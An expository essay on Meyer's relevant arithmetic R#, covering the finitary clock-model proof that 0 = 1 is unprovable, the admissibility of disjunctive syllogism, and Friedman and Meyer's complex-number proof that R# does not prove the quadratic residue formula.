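In a 1976 abstract, Meyer described only the two-hour clock and then said that every other incorrect equation may "similarly" be refuted. Mortensen, in *A Remark on Relevant Arithmetic*, recalls reading this around 1980 and being struck by an apparent error. The claim seems wrong because the two-hour clock excludes only equations whose sides differ by an odd number, but it is correct if one may choose a new clock for each equation.

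The negative half of Slaney's divisibility law follows from the same models. Suppose that a and b differ by k, where k is more than 1 and does not divide the difference between c and d. In the model of arithmetic modulo k, a = b has the value 0 and c = d has the value −1, so R# does not prove a = b → c = d. The case k = 1 does not arise, because 1 divides every difference. If a and b are the same number, then c = d is false, and any of these models that gives c = d the value −1 also gives the implication the value −1.

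Ruling out an incorrect algebraic identity takes one more step, substituting numbers for the variables. Meyer's example is (x + y)(x + y) = xx + xy + yy. If R# proved this identity, it would also prove the instance in which x and y are both 1. That instance reduces to 4 = 3, which the two-hour clock rules out.

This method requires every incorrect identity to fail for some particular numbers. Meyer leaves the short proof of this to the reader. Suppose an identity has one variable, x, and its highest power is k. Unless the two sides are the same polynomial, they agree for at most k values of x, so at least one of the numbers 0, 1, …, k gives a false equation. With several variables, we can apply this argument to one variable at a time.

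The identity x³ + 2x = 3x², where the powers abbreviate repeated multiplication, shows why the search may have to go beyond small numbers. It is correct when x is 0, 1 or 2, but when x is 3 it becomes 33 = 27. Because the two sides then differ by 6, a four-hour clock excludes the identity, but clocks with two, three or six hours do not.

### How the senses come apart

With these models we can find systems that are consistent in one sense and not in the next. Each system in this table adds one false axiom to R#:

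| Added axiom | What the system proves | What it still does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| 0 = 1 | Every equation | Every sentence |
| 0 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 6 and other false equations | 0 = 1 |
| 0 ≠ 0 | A contradiction | Any false equation |

The first row relies on a model with a single number and four truth values. Slaney notes that in this model every equation is designated but 0 ≠ 0 → 2 + 2 = 4 is not. The second row holds because 0 = 2 has the value 0 in the two-hour clock.

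The third row bears most directly on what Meyer's proof is worth. Since 0 = 0 has the value 0 on every clock, so does 0 ≠ 0. We can therefore add 0 ≠ 0 as an axiom, and every clock that excluded a false equation will still exclude it. Meyer and Mortensen study a much stronger contradictory system, RMω, which consists of the sentences that hold on every clock, including models with longer scales of truth values. RMω contains both 0 = 0 and 0 ≠ 0, but no false equation between numbers.

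A hidden contradiction in R#, unlike one in PA, would therefore leave its sums intact.

### Why the proof is finitary

Suppose someone presents a list of formulas as a proof of 0 = 1 in R#. We can calculate the value of each line on the two-hour clock. A line with k variables has 2ᵏ cases, since each variable can stand for 0 or 1, and the tables settle each case. The last line has the value −1, so the list contains a first undesignated line. That line cannot be an axiom, because the axioms are designated. It also cannot follow by a rule from earlier lines, because those are all designated and the rules preserve designation. The alleged proof therefore contains a mistake at that line.

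This is the kind of result Hilbert wanted, a procedure for dealing with any particular list someone produces. The procedure never treats the natural numbers as a completed infinite collection. R# has infinitely many axioms, because each logical axiom and the induction principle have an instance for every formula, but the check covers them all because it considers the values that the parts of an axiom can have, not the parts themselves. The extension to other equations is finitary for the same reason, since the difference between the two sides determines which clock to use.

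Meyer and Mortensen compare using Gentzen's transfinite induction against 0 = 1 to "sending a nuclear device to do the work of a flyswatter". The comparison is a little unfair to Gentzen, whose theorem excludes every contradiction from PA, a system that the clocks do not cover. Disjunctive syllogism is the obstacle, because it can lead from designated values to an undesignated one. On the two-hour clock, 0 = 0 and "0 ≠ 0 or 0 = 1" both have the designated value 0, but the rule derives 0 = 1 from them, which has the undesignated value −1. Finding the first undesignated line in a proof that uses this rule therefore may not reveal a mistake.

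The simplicity of the calculation also makes it possible to formalize the proof in arithmetic, including in R# itself.

We can also calculate the value of any sentence on a given clock, because each quantifier ranges over finitely many hours. Meyer and Mortensen conclude that the set of sentences designated in each model is decidable, whereas no mechanical procedure decides which sentences are theorems of PA. We can therefore test a proposed axiom without knowing whether it is true. If it is designated on the two-hour clock, adding it to R# cannot make 0 = 1 provable.

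True axioms without → pass the test. If a sentence without → is true of the ordinary natural numbers, it never has the value −1 on any clock, and if it is false, it never has the value +1. Equations fit this pattern because true ones have the value 0 and false ones have 0 or −1. Negation swaps true with false and +1 with −1, so it preserves the pattern, as do "and", "or" and the quantifiers. This supports Meyer's claim that the consistency proof still works after adding classical truths of arithmetic to R#.

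### Falsehoods that the clocks do not exclude

Both true and false sentences can have the value 0, so a clock rules out a false sentence as a theorem only if it gives that sentence the value −1. No clock gives −1 to 0 ≠ 0. Since any contradiction in R# implies 0 ≠ 0, these models cannot show that R# is free of contradiction. Anyone who trusts PA can still infer this, because R# is a subsystem of PA, but that inference is not finitary.

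The choice of formula affects how closely the result matches Hilbert's aim. Meyer describes 0 = 1 as exactly the formula that Hilbert's program sought to prove underivable, but Hilbert's own reduction, as Zach recounts it, used ¬0 = 0. The clocks rule out 0 = 1 as a theorem of R# but cannot rule out ¬0 = 0, so Meyer's description fits the later custom of using 0 = 1 better than it fits Hilbert.

Meyer replies that arithmetic and logic need different guarantees. On this view, negation belongs to logic, "which we reason through and do not reason to". We want to know that reasoning through negation will not give us wrong sums, and we can use the clocks to prove that it won't.

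The reply does not cover every falsehood that the clocks fail to exclude, because some of them look thoroughly arithmetical. One is ∃x(x′ = 0), the statement that some number has 0 as its successor. It has the value 0 on every clock, because the successor of the last hour is 0. The equations 1 = 0, 2 = 0, 3 = 0 and so on each fail on some clock, but no single clock excludes them all. R# proves ∀x(0 ≠ x′), the negation of ∃x(x′ = 0), so a proof of ∃x(x′ = 0) would create a contradiction, and finitary methods of this kind cannot rule out such a proof.

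The same thing happens with the irrationality of √2. If √2 were a ratio of whole numbers, there would be numbers x and y with x × x = 2 × (y′ × y′), where writing the denominator as y′ ensures that it is not 0. On any clock we can take x to be 0 and y to be the last hour, so that y′ is also 0. Both sides are then 0, and the false existence claim has a designated value. A three-hour clock does exclude the simpler falsehood that 2 is a perfect square, because the squares of 0, 1 and 2 on it are 0, 1 and 1.

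Meyer could point out that ∃ abbreviates ¬∀¬ in R#, so these sentences contain hidden negations. He also admits that the quantifiers raise problems similar to those of negation. The guarantee still covers calculations and algebraic identities, but not the general statements that make up most of number theory.

A sentence's designated value is also no evidence that R# proves it. Slaney lists several sentences that these models accept although R# does not prove them, including ¬∃x∃y(x = y), which denies that any number equals any number, even itself. On a six-hour clock, 0 = 2 and 0 = 1 both have the value −1, so 0 = 2 → 0 = 1 has the value +1, although the two-hour clock rules it out as a theorem. Slaney also constructs a model for the six-hour clock with fourteen truth values, in which 0 = 2 and 0 = 3 have different values and neither implies the other. Such models give a better picture of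 what implies what in R#, but the proof that 0 = 1 is not a theorem does not need them.

### Exponentiation

The proof also depends on which operations the language includes. Successor, addition and multiplication all work on a clock. If two numbers fall on the same hour, adding 5 to both or multiplying both by 5 gives two results that fall on the same hour as each other.

Exponents do not behave this way. On a three-hour clock, 0 and 3 are the same hour, but 2⁰ is 1 and 2³ is 8, which falls on hour 2. R# avoids the problem because it has no symbol for exponentiation. Meyer allows x³ as an abbreviation of x × x × x, but this works only for a fixed exponent, so it does not define 2^x for a variable x.

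Suppose that we add powers of 2 to the language, with axioms modelled on those for addition and multiplication:

- 2^0 = 1
- 2^(x′) = 2^x × 2
- x = y → 2^x = 2^y

The third axiom allows us to replace equals by equals inside an exponent, as R# already allows inside sums and products. Now let n be any number greater than 1, and consider what follows from 0 = n:

1. 0 = n → 2^0 = 2^n (replacing equals in the exponent)
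2. 0 = n → 1 = 2^n (calculating 2^0)
3. 0 = n → 0 = 2^n − 1 (subtracting 1 from both sides, where 2^n − 1 stands for the resulting numeral)

The assumption 0 = n thus makes both n and 2^n − 1 equal to 0. Slaney shows that, in R#, 0 = i and 0 = j together are equivalent to 0 = g, where g is the greatest common divisor of i and j. If i and j both equal 0, they equal each other, so their difference is also 0. Repeated subtraction leads to g, as in Euclid's algorithm.

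So 0 = n implies 0 = g, where g is the greatest common divisor of n and 2^n − 1. When n is greater than 1, g is smaller than n, because n does not divide 2^n − 1. Suppose it did, and let p be the smallest prime factor of n. Then 2^n leaves remainder 1 on division by p. Since 2^n − 1 is odd, p is odd, so by Fermat's little theorem 2^(p − 1) also leaves remainder 1. Let k be the smallest positive exponent for which 2^k leaves remainder 1. Then k divides both n and p − 1. But n and p − 1 have no common factor above 1, because every prime factor of p − 1 is smaller than p. So k = 1, which means that p divides 2 − 1 = 1, and this is impossible.

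If g is greater than 1, we repeat the argument with g in place of n. The numbers keep getting smaller until they reach 1. For example, if n is 6, then 2⁶ − 1 is 63, and the greatest common divisor of 6 and 63 is 3. Next, 2³ − 1 is 7, and the greatest common divisor of 3 and 7 is 1. Hence 0 = 6 implies 0 = 3, which implies 0 = 1.

The enlarged system therefore proves 0 = n → 0 = 1 for every n above 1. On a clock with n hours this implication has the value −1, since 0 = n has the value 0 and 0 = 1 has the value −1. No clock with more than one hour is a model of the enlarged system, and on a one-hour clock 0 = 1 is designated, so the finitary proof no longer works. Anyone who trusts ordinary arithmetic still has reason to think that 0 = 1 is unprovable, because the system's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers if we read → as the material conditional.

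Simpler functions have the same effect. The predecessor of a positive number n is n − 1, and formal arithmetic usually sets the predecessor of 0 to 0. If 0 = n, then replacing equals gives 0 = n − 1, so n = n − 1 and hence 0 = 1. The factorial function also leads to 0 = 1. If 0 = n, then 0! = n!, and since 0! is 1, 1 = n!. But n! is a multiple of n, so 0 = n! as well, and therefore 0 = 1.

R# has no symbol for powers, but it can express them. Meyer and Mortensen note that R# can represent every primitive recursive function, including exponentiation, by a formula. Let P(x, y) be such a formula for "y is the x-th power of 2". R# proves P(0, 1), and replacing 0 by n shows that 0 = n implies P(n, 1). R# also proves P(n, m), where m is the numeral for the actual value of 2^n. To infer 1 = m, we would need the principle that 2 has only one n-th power, in the form (P(n, 1) ∧ P(n, m)) → 1 = m. R#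 cannot prove this relevant implication for every n above 1, since it would then prove 0 = n → 0 = 1, which the clocks rule out. In Meyer's terms, the uniqueness of powers can be an arithmetical fact in R# but not a law.

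## Disjunctive syllogism and the place of classical arithmetic in R#

Classically, we draw conclusions from an arithmetical fact of the form A ⊃ B by disjunctive syllogism, or γ, which lets us infer B from A and A ⊃ B. The name γ comes from a logic that Wilhelm Ackermann published in 1956. *Failures of γ* (Øgaard and Standefer, 2025) recounts how Alan Ross Anderson and Nuel Belnap dropped the rule from that logic to obtain E, a close relative of R. How much classical arithmetic R# contains depends on whether dropping the rule also loses theorems.

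### Three claims about one rule

Someone who says that γ "holds" in a logic may mean any of three things:

| Claim | What it requires | True of R and RQ? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant implication | (A ∧ (¬A ∨ B)) → B is a theorem for all A and B. | No |
| Derivability | The axioms and rules lead from A and ¬A ∨ B to B, even when A and ¬A ∨ B are only assumptions. | No |
| Admissibility | Whenever A and ¬A ∨ B are both theorems, B is a theorem too. | Yes |

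If the implication were a theorem, we could join the two premises with "and" and apply modus ponens, so γ would be derivable. Every derivable rule is also admissible. Neither converse holds. We can derive B → B from A because B → B is an axiom, but A → (B → B) is not a theorem of R. And γ is admissible in R but not derivable.

The first two claims are false because, in the three-valued tables, A and ¬A ∨ B can both have the value 0 while B has the value −1. This example does not refute admissibility, which concerns only theorems, because a designated sentence need not be a theorem.

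Anderson listed the admissibility of γ in E as an open problem in 1963 and thought it might hold "by a sort of lucky accident". Meyer and J. Michael Dunn proved in 1969 that γ is admissible in both E and R, and with Hugues Leblanc they extended the result to RQ in 1974. Their argument shows that B has a proof whenever A and ¬A ∨ B do, but it does not build B's proof from the other two. Slaney thinks admissibility suits the outlook behind R, which is that classical logic is right about "not", "and" and "or" and needs only a better theory of implication.

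### What γ would have given R#

We can formulate PA so that its only rule is modus ponens for ⊃, which is γ. Every axiom of this formulation is a theorem of R#. R proves the tautologies, and the arithmetical axioms of R# imply their counterparts with ⊃, since A → B implies A ⊃ B.

Induction takes more work, because R# requires the step from x to x′ to be a relevant implication. The classical axiom is (A(0) ∧ ∀x(A(x) ⊃ A(x′))) ⊃ ∀xA(x). Let D be the sentence ¬A(0) ∨ ∃y(A(y) ∧ ¬A(y′)), which denies the left side. The axiom then amounts to D ∨ ∀xA(x), and R# proves it as follows:

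1. D ∨ A(0) (since ¬A(0) is part of D)
2. (0 = 0 ∧ A(x)) → (A(x) ∧ (A(x′) ∨ ¬A(x′))) (since 0 = 0 implies every theorem)
3. (0 = 0 ∧ A(x)) → (A(x′) ∨ (A(x) ∧ ¬A(x′))) (distributing "and" over "or")
4. (0 = 0 ∧ A(x)) → (D ∨ A(x′)) (since A(x) ∧ ¬A(x′) implies D)
5. (0 = 0 ∧ (D ∨ A(x))) → (D ∨ A(x′)) (from line 4, since D implies D ∨ A(x′))
6. D ∨ A(x) (induction, from lines 1 and 5)
7. D ∨ ∀xA(x) (moving ∀ past "or")

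This theorem does not lift the restriction on induction. Suppose we have proved A(0) and A(x) ⊃ A(x′). To obtain ∀xA(x) from the classical axiom, we must detach it from a material conditional, which requires γ.

If γ were admissible in R#, we could show line by line that every step of a PA proof is a theorem of R#. R# would then prove every theorem of PA exactly as stated. Since every sentence without → that R# proves is also provable in PA, the two systems would prove the same sentences in the classical vocabulary. Meyer could then have told classical mathematicians that they would lose none of their theorems by reasoning relevantly.

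Without γ, Meyer had to recover classical theorems one at a time. The cancellation law, which is a fact in R# but not a law in his sense, is an example. Let x < y abbreviate ∃z(x + z′ = y), and let x ≶ y mean that x < y or y < x.

1. x ≶ y → (x × z′) ≶ (y × z′) (multiplying by a positive number preserves order)
2. x = y ∨ x ≶ y (of two numbers, either they are equal or one is larger)
3. x = y ∨ (x × z′) ≶ (y × z′) (from lines 1 and 2)
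4. x = y ∨ x × z′ ≠ y × z′ (since a ≶ b → a ≠ b)
5. x × z′ = y × z′ ⊃ x = y (rewriting line 4)

Every inference here rests on a relevant implication, and ⊃ appears only in the result. Meyer recovered the theorems of two sections of Kleene's textbook in this way, up to the uniqueness of quotients and remainders. In the 1976 abstract, Meyer reported that every classical law investigated so far was provable in R# when stated in the classical vocabulary. The reported examples were encouraging but all elementary, and Meyer offered no conjecture about γ there. In *Arithmetic Formulated Relevantly*, Meyer supposed that γ was admissible, because logicians had proved it for many relevant systems.

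### A translation that needs no γ

R# contains all of PA in a slightly disguised form. Let f be the sentence 0 ≠ 0. For any sentence A without →:

**A is a theorem of PA if and only if A ∨ f is a theorem of R#.**

The translation works because a weakened form of γ, which Slaney calls γf, is derivable in R#. It leads from A ∨ f and (¬A ∨ B) ∨ f to B ∨ f:

1. A ∨ f (premise)
2. (¬A ∨ B) ∨ f (premise)
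3. (A ∧ (¬A ∨ B)) ∨ f (from lines 1 and 2, by distribution)
4. ((A ∧ ¬A) ∨ B) ∨ f (distributing again, inside the first part)
5. (f ∨ B) ∨ f (since A ∧ ¬A implies f)
6. B ∨ f (removing the repetition)

In classical logic, we would delete the contradiction A ∧ ¬A at line 4 as impossible. R# does not allow this, but we can replace the contradiction with f, which every contradiction implies.

If we add "∨ f" to each line of any proof in PA, the last line becomes a theorem of R#. The axioms remain theorems of R# because A implies A ∨ f, and each use of modus ponens becomes a use of γf. Conversely, if R# proves A ∨ f, then so does PA. PA also proves 0 = 0, so A follows by disjunctive syllogism.

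One can read "A or f" as "A, unless arithmetic contradicts itself". Someone who is sure that arithmetic is consistent will find the "or f" harmless, but to a relevant logician it shows that the proof may depend on dismissing a contradictory case. R# proves ¬f, which amounts to 0 = 0, but has no general rule for removing f from a disjunction.

A rule allowing us to infer A from A ∨ f would be equivalent to γ, as Meyer shows. The sentence f ∨ A is the same as 0 = 0 ⊃ A, so if γ is admissible and R# proves A ∨ f, it also proves A. Conversely, suppose that we may always remove f. If A and ¬A ∨ B are theorems, then γf gives B ∨ f, and removing f gives B. R# and PA therefore prove the same sentences in the classical vocabulary exactly when γ is admissible in R#. Harvey Friedman and Meyer showed in 1992 that γ is not admissible, so for some theorems A of PA, R# proves A ∨ f but not A.

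A drawback of the translation is that the finitary proof does not rule out translations of false sentences. On every clock f has the value 0, so A ∨ f is designated whatever A is. The clocks exclude 2 + 2 = 5 as a theorem of R#, but not "2 + 2 = 5 or f". If PA proved 2 + 2 = 5, R# would prove this disjunction, so the clocks do not rule out a proof of 2 + 2 = 5 in PA.

### Contradictions in R# and in PA

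The translation also settles how the consistency of R# relates to that of PA. For this we need the implication 0 = 1 → f, which R# proves in five steps:

1. 0 = 0 → (0 ≠ 1 → 0 ≠ 1) (0 = 0 implies that every sentence implies itself)
2. 0 ≠ 1 → (0 = 0 → 0 ≠ 1) (swapping the two antecedents)
3. 0 ≠ 1 (an instance of the axiom 0 ≠ x′)
4. 0 = 0 → 0 ≠ 1 (modus ponens, from lines 2 and 3)
5. 0 = 1 → 0 ≠ 0 (negating both sides and swapping them)

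The two-hour clock rules out the converse, f → 0 = 1.

Suppose that PA is inconsistent. It then proves 0 = 1, so R# proves "0 = 1 or f". Both halves of this disjunction imply f, so R# proves f. Since R# also proves 0 = 0, it contains a contradiction. In the other direction, a contradiction in R# would also give one in PA, because replacing → with ⊃ turns any proof in R# into a proof in PA. Hence:

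**R# is negation consistent if and only if PA is consistent.**

Both halves of this argument are finitary, since each gives a mechanical procedure for turning one proof into another. A finitary proof that R# is free of contradiction would therefore yield a finitary proof that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof, assuming PA is consistent and finitary methods do not go beyond PA.

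A contradiction is therefore no less likely in R# than in PA, but it would lead to 0 = 1 only in PA.

### Why γ could have no finitary proof

If γ were admissible in R#, this difference would disappear. Suppose that γ is admissible and that someone presents a proof of 0 = 1 in PA:

1. By the translation, R# proves f ∨ 0 = 1.
2. This sentence is 0 = 0 ⊃ 0 = 1, and R# proves 0 = 0, so by γ it also proves 0 = 1.
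3. The two-hour clock shows that R# does not prove 0 = 1.

The alleged proof therefore cannot exist, and PA is consistent. The translation and the clock calculation are finitary, so only the appeal to γ could go beyond finitary methods. A finitary proof of γ would therefore give a finitary proof that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out if PA is consistent. If PA is inconsistent, γ is not admissible, because R# would then prove 0 = 1.

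Meyer understood this from the beginning. He warned in the 1976 abstract that a proof of γ for R#, "if there is one, cannot be elementary". This did not rule out a proof by stronger methods, like those Gentzen used for PA. Meyer already knew that γ is admissible if we strengthen R# with the ω-rule, which lets us infer ∀xA(x) from the infinitely many premises A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on.

The consistency of PA would not have been enough to establish γ. Øgaard and Standefer give a simple sufficient condition, stated for logics, but their proof also works for theories such as R#. A system is *prime* if it proves a disjunction only when it proves one of the two sides. If a prime system is free of contradiction and proves A and ¬A ∨ B, it must prove ¬A or B. It cannot prove ¬A, so it proves B. R# does not meet this condition if PA is consistent. Let G be Rosser's variant of Gödel's sentence, which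 avoids Gödel's extra assumption. R# proves G ∨ ¬G, but PA proves neither G nor ¬G, so R# proves neither. This removed the easiest route to a proof of γ but did not refute it, because R is not prime either and still admits the rule. Meyer suspected that the incompleteness of R# might leave it without "the necessary stability to admit γ".

Meyer could not infer that R# admits γ from the fact that RQ does, because adding axioms to a logic can destroy this property even when the axioms are consistent. For example, adding the axioms p and ¬p ∨ q to R, where p and q are unrelated propositional letters, gives a consistent theory, since both axioms are true if p and q are. But the theory does not prove q, because the tables allow p to have the value 0 and q the value −1. The axioms of arithmetic might have had a similar effect on RQ, and only a study of arithmetic itself could determine whether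 they did.

### Recent work on γ

Proofs that γ is admissible in first-order relevant logics were long scarce. Ferenz and Ferguson (2024), in *γ-Admissibility in First-Order Relevant Logics*, proved that the rule is admissible in the first-order extensions of a wide range of relevant logics that accept "A or not-A". They considered versions with and without the axiom that moves ∀ past "or", which R# needs for the last step in proving classical induction. Their method uses "normal" models, in which exactly one of A and ¬A holds at the point that determines truth in the model. If A and ¬A ∨ B both hold there, ¬A does not, so B must hold.

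The same two logicians extended the result to logics with operators for necessity and possibility in a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Third Workshop* (Bimbó, ed., 2025). They conjecture that their method cannot handle some principles for exchanging these operators with quantifiers.

Øgaard and Standefer look for logics in which γ fails and find many, some weaker than R and some stronger. One of them adds the axiom A ∨ (A → B) to R. The three-valued tables satisfy this axiom, because if A is undesignated, then A → B has the value +1. Now let A be ¬(C → C):

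1. ¬(C → C) ∨ (¬(C → C) → B) (an instance of the new axiom)
2. C → C (an axiom of R)
3. ¬(C → C) → B (from lines 1 and 2 by γ)

Line 3 is not a theorem of the enlarged logic, since it has the value −1 when C is 0 and B is −1. Making it a theorem would violate relevance, because B can be any sentence. A logic with this axiom therefore cannot have both γ and relevance.

Øgaard and Standefer conclude from such cases that the admissibility of γ is a test of whether a logic's axioms fit together. They regard a logic as incoherent if it proves a material conditional and its antecedent but not its consequent. They propose this test for logics, not for theories with axioms of their own, and it is not obvious that R# should have to pass it. A defender of the test could say that R# endorses A and "not-A or B" as truths about numbers and should therefore endorse B. Meyer anticipated the reply that γ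 is a factual principle, not a structural one, and that an arithmetic might therefore do better without it.

The reply defends R# as a system for studying what follows from what. It gives less support to Meyer's hope that relevant reasoning would confirm the theorems mathematicians already accept. Ferenz and Ferguson write that the failure of γ in R# "dealt a serious blow to the whole project".

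## Friedman and Meyer's theorem that Peano arithmetic proves more

In 1987, Meyer and Mortensen still thought R# was probably the better system for arithmetic that they wanted, although "not all of the technical evidence is yet in". Harvey Friedman, an American logician, later supplied evidence against R#. Friedman and Meyer (1992), in *Whither relevant arithmetic?*, showed that R# does not prove the quadratic residue formula (QRF), a theorem of PA that contains neither negation nor implication.

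### What the formula says

QRF says that for every odd number m there is a number y such that y − z² has no common factor with m, whatever number z is. (The number 1 does not count as a common factor.) Ferguson and Priest print it in this form, where 2x + 1 stands for m:

∀x∃y∀z∃a∃b (a(2x + 1) + b(y − z²) = 1)

Here x, y and z are natural numbers, but a and b may be negative. The equation expresses, without using negation, that 2x + 1 and y − z² have no common factor greater than 1. Any number that divides both also divides the left side of the equation, so it divides 1. Conversely, if two numbers have no common factor, Euclid's algorithm finds suitable a and b (Bézout's lemma). For example, 15 and −14 have no common factor, and 1 × 15 + 1 × (−14) = 1.

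The language of arithmetic has no negative numbers, so the formula needs rewriting. We replace the integer a by a difference a − c of two natural numbers, and the integer b by b − d. Then we multiply out and move every term with a minus sign to the other side:

a(2x + 1) + by + dz² = c(2x + 1) + dy + bz² + 1

With ∀x∃y∀z∃a∃b∃c∃d in front, this is a sentence about natural numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and equality. The example with 15 and −14 comes from x = 7, y = 2 and z = 4. Taking a = b = 1 and c = d = 0 makes both sides 17.

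We treat ∃ and ∨ as primitive symbols with their own axioms, not as abbreviations containing ¬, so that formulas using them can count as negation-free. This does not change what R# proves.

### Why the formula is true

A number y is a quadratic residue modulo p if some square leaves the same remainder as y on division by p. If y is not a residue, p does not divide y − z² for any z. Every odd prime p has non-residues. The squares of z and p − z leave the same remainder, so the p possible remainders of z give only (p + 1)/2 remainders of squares.

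To prove QRF for a given m, we need a single y that is a non-residue for all the prime factors of m at once. The Chinese remainder theorem supplies it. According to this theorem, we may choose the remainders of a number on division by several moduli independently, provided that no two of the moduli have a common factor. Two examples use these remainders:

| Prime | Remainders of squares | Remaining choices for y |
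|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 7 | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 6 |

For m = 15, whose prime factors are 3 and 5, we can take y = 2, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by either prime. The values of y − z² begin 2, 1, −2, −7, −14, −23, and no value in the sequence is divisible by 3 or 5.

For m = 21 the choice y = 2 fails, because 2 − 3² = −7 shares the factor 7 with 21. Instead, y must leave remainder 2 modulo 3 and can leave, say, remainder 3 modulo 7. The numbers with remainder 3 modulo 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and y = 17 works because it is the first of these with remainder 2 modulo 3. Choosing remainder 5 modulo 7 gives the smaller solution y = 5.

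PA can prove the general case by induction on m. If m is 1, any y will do. Otherwise, let p be a prime factor of m, and let n be the largest divisor of m that p does not divide. Since n is smaller than m, we may assume some y₀ works for n. The Chinese remainder theorem then gives a y that has the same remainder as y₀ modulo n and is a non-residue modulo p. Every prime factor of m is either p or a factor of n, so this y works for m.

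### Why R# does not prove it

The clocks cannot show that QRF is unprovable, since a true sentence without → never has the value −1 on any clock. On the five-hour clock, for instance, x = 2 makes 2x + 1 equal to 0, but QRF still holds because 2 is not a square there. Friedman and Meyer needed a number system in which every number is a square, and they chose the complex numbers, the system that extends the real numbers with a square root of −1. Their proof has four steps:

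1. Every negation-free theorem of R# has a proof that uses no axiom containing negation.
2. Such a proof yields a proof in PA without the axiom 0 ≠ x′.
3. The complex numbers satisfy all the axioms of this weakened PA.
4. QRF is false of the complex numbers.

Meyer and Igor Urbas proved the first step in 1986. Ferguson and Priest (2021), in *Robert Meyer's Publications on Relevant Arithmetic*, give "A or not-A" as an example of an axiom that such proofs don't need. In logical terms, R# is a *conservative extension* of its negation-free part, meaning that adding negation yields no new theorems in the negation-free vocabulary. The negation-free part still includes →, so the proofs may use relevant logic's laws of implication.

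In the second step, we replace → with ⊃ throughout the negation-free proof. The proof does not use 0 ≠ x′, the only arithmetical axiom of R# that contains a negation. All the other axioms become theorems of Friedman and Meyer's P+, a slightly weakened PA that we can take to be PA without 0 ≠ x′. A ⊃ B abbreviates "not-A or B", but this negation is allowed because P+ keeps all of classical logic.

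The third step is to interpret x′ as x + 1 and give 0, addition and multiplication their usual meanings. The axioms for equality, successor, addition and multiplication are then familiar algebraic facts. The deleted axiom is false, because 0 is the successor of −1.

Induction is the surprising part, because it should guarantee that we can reach every number from 0 by adding 1, and we cannot reach −1/2 this way. Meyer and Mortensen call such numbers "alien intruders", a phrase they take from the nineteenth-century mathematician Richard Dedekind, who wanted axioms that would keep them out. But PA's induction axioms cover only properties that some formula expresses, so they don't exclude these numbers if no formula separates them from 0, 1, 2 and so on.

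No formula does so in the complex numbers, because every set of complex numbers that a formula defines is either finite or contains all but finitely many complex numbers. The solutions of a polynomial equation in x form such a set, since there are finitely many of them unless the equation holds for every x. Combining such sets by "not", "and" and "or" always produces another set of this kind. Quantifiers add no new sets, because Alfred Tarski showed that every formula about the complex numbers is equivalent to one without quantifiers. For example, ∃z(x × z = 1) means that x is not 0.

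Now suppose that a formula defines a set S that contains 0 and also contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Then:

1. S contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, so it is infinite and leaves out only finitely many complex numbers.
2. If S left out a number c, it would also leave out c − 1, since otherwise it would contain c.
3. For the same reason it would leave out c − 2, c − 3 and so on, which is infinitely many numbers.
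4. This contradicts line 1, so S contains every complex number.

The real numbers would not have worked in place of the complex numbers, because induction fails in them. The formula ∃z(z × z = x) defines the non-negative reals, a set that contains 0 and is closed under adding 1 but leaves out −1. Every complex number has a square root, so the formula is true of all of them and gives no counterexample to induction. The existence of these square roots also makes QRF false.

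For the fourth step, let x be −1/2, so that 2x + 1 = 0. For any y, let z be a square root of y, so that y − z² = 0. The equation in QRF becomes a × 0 + b × 0 = 1, which has no solution. In the version for natural numbers, the left side becomes by + dy and the right side becomes dy + by + 1, so they are never equal.

QRF is therefore not a theorem of P+. R# does not prove it either, because the first two steps would turn any proof of it in R# into one in P+. The axiom 0 ≠ x′ yields new theorems without negation in PA but not in R#.

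### The same model with three values

Ferguson and Priest's bibliography describes the complex numbers as a model of R#, while Friedman and Meyer's abstract mentions only P+. Both are correct for a suitable choice of truth values. The complex numbers make 0 ≠ x′ false when there are two values, but they satisfy every axiom of R# with the three values from the clocks. This gives a proof that does not depend on Meyer and Urbas.

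Equations true of the complex numbers now have the value 0 and all others have the value −1. The rules for the connectives and quantifiers stay the same. The axiom 0 ≠ x′ has the value 0 when x is −1 and +1 otherwise, so it is designated. Apart from induction, the other axioms hold for the same reasons as on the clocks.

To verify induction, suppose that A(0) is designated and that A(x) → A(x′) is designated for every complex number x. The three-valued tables are simple enough that an ordinary formula defines the set of numbers x for which A(x) is designated. This set contains 0, and it contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. By the argument about S, it contains every complex number.

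Every theorem of R# therefore has a designated value in this model. QRF contains neither negation nor →, so its value is 0 if it is true of the complex numbers and −1 if it is false. QRF is false of them, so R# does not prove it. The reasoning resembles the proof that 0 = 1 is not a theorem but is less elementary because the model is infinite and we need Tarski's result to verify induction.

### The failure of γ

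If γ were admissible in R#, then R# would prove every theorem of PA that contains no →. QRF is such a theorem, and R# does not prove it, so γ is not admissible. The translation of PA into R# also provides a specific counterexample to the rule:

- R# proves 0 = 0.
- R# proves "0 ≠ 0 or QRF", because PA proves QRF.
- R# does not prove QRF.

Friedman's counterexample rules out every proof of γ for R#, including proofs by infinitary methods like Gentzen's.

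The counterexample also shows that R# cannot use the axiom 0 ≠ x′ to derive QRF as PA does. Classically, PA's other axioms prove that either some number has 0 as its successor or QRF holds. In PA, 0 ≠ x′ rules out the first case, so QRF follows. This step is a disjunctive syllogism, which is not available in R#, even though 0 ≠ x′ is an axiom there too. The complex numbers are an example of the first case, since 0 has a predecessor there and QRF is false.

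The proof of QRF uses the axiom 0 ≠ z′ when we count the remainders of squares. We concluded that some remainders are left over because (p + 1)/2 is less than p. This kind of argument relies on the fact that no number is less than itself, which amounts to the axiom, because if x < x, then x + z′ = x for some z, and subtracting x leaves z′ = 0. In the complex numbers, u < v holds for all u and v, since we can choose z to be v − u − 1, so comparing sizes excludes nothing.

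R# proves that no number is less than itself, and it can use 0 ≠ x′ to refute equations. But if a proof by cases reaches the case x < x, R# cannot drop that case. It can only derive f from it, so the conclusion still includes "or f".

### What survives

Friedman and Meyer still say that R# readily proves "the most conspicuous theorems" of PA. Meyer and Restall (1999) are more exact in *"Strenge" Arithmetics*, a paper on arithmetic in a relative of R. They note that R# proves every theorem of PA that f relevantly implies. This holds because R# proves B ∨ f whenever B is a theorem of PA. If R# also proves f → B, then both disjuncts imply B, so R# proves B.

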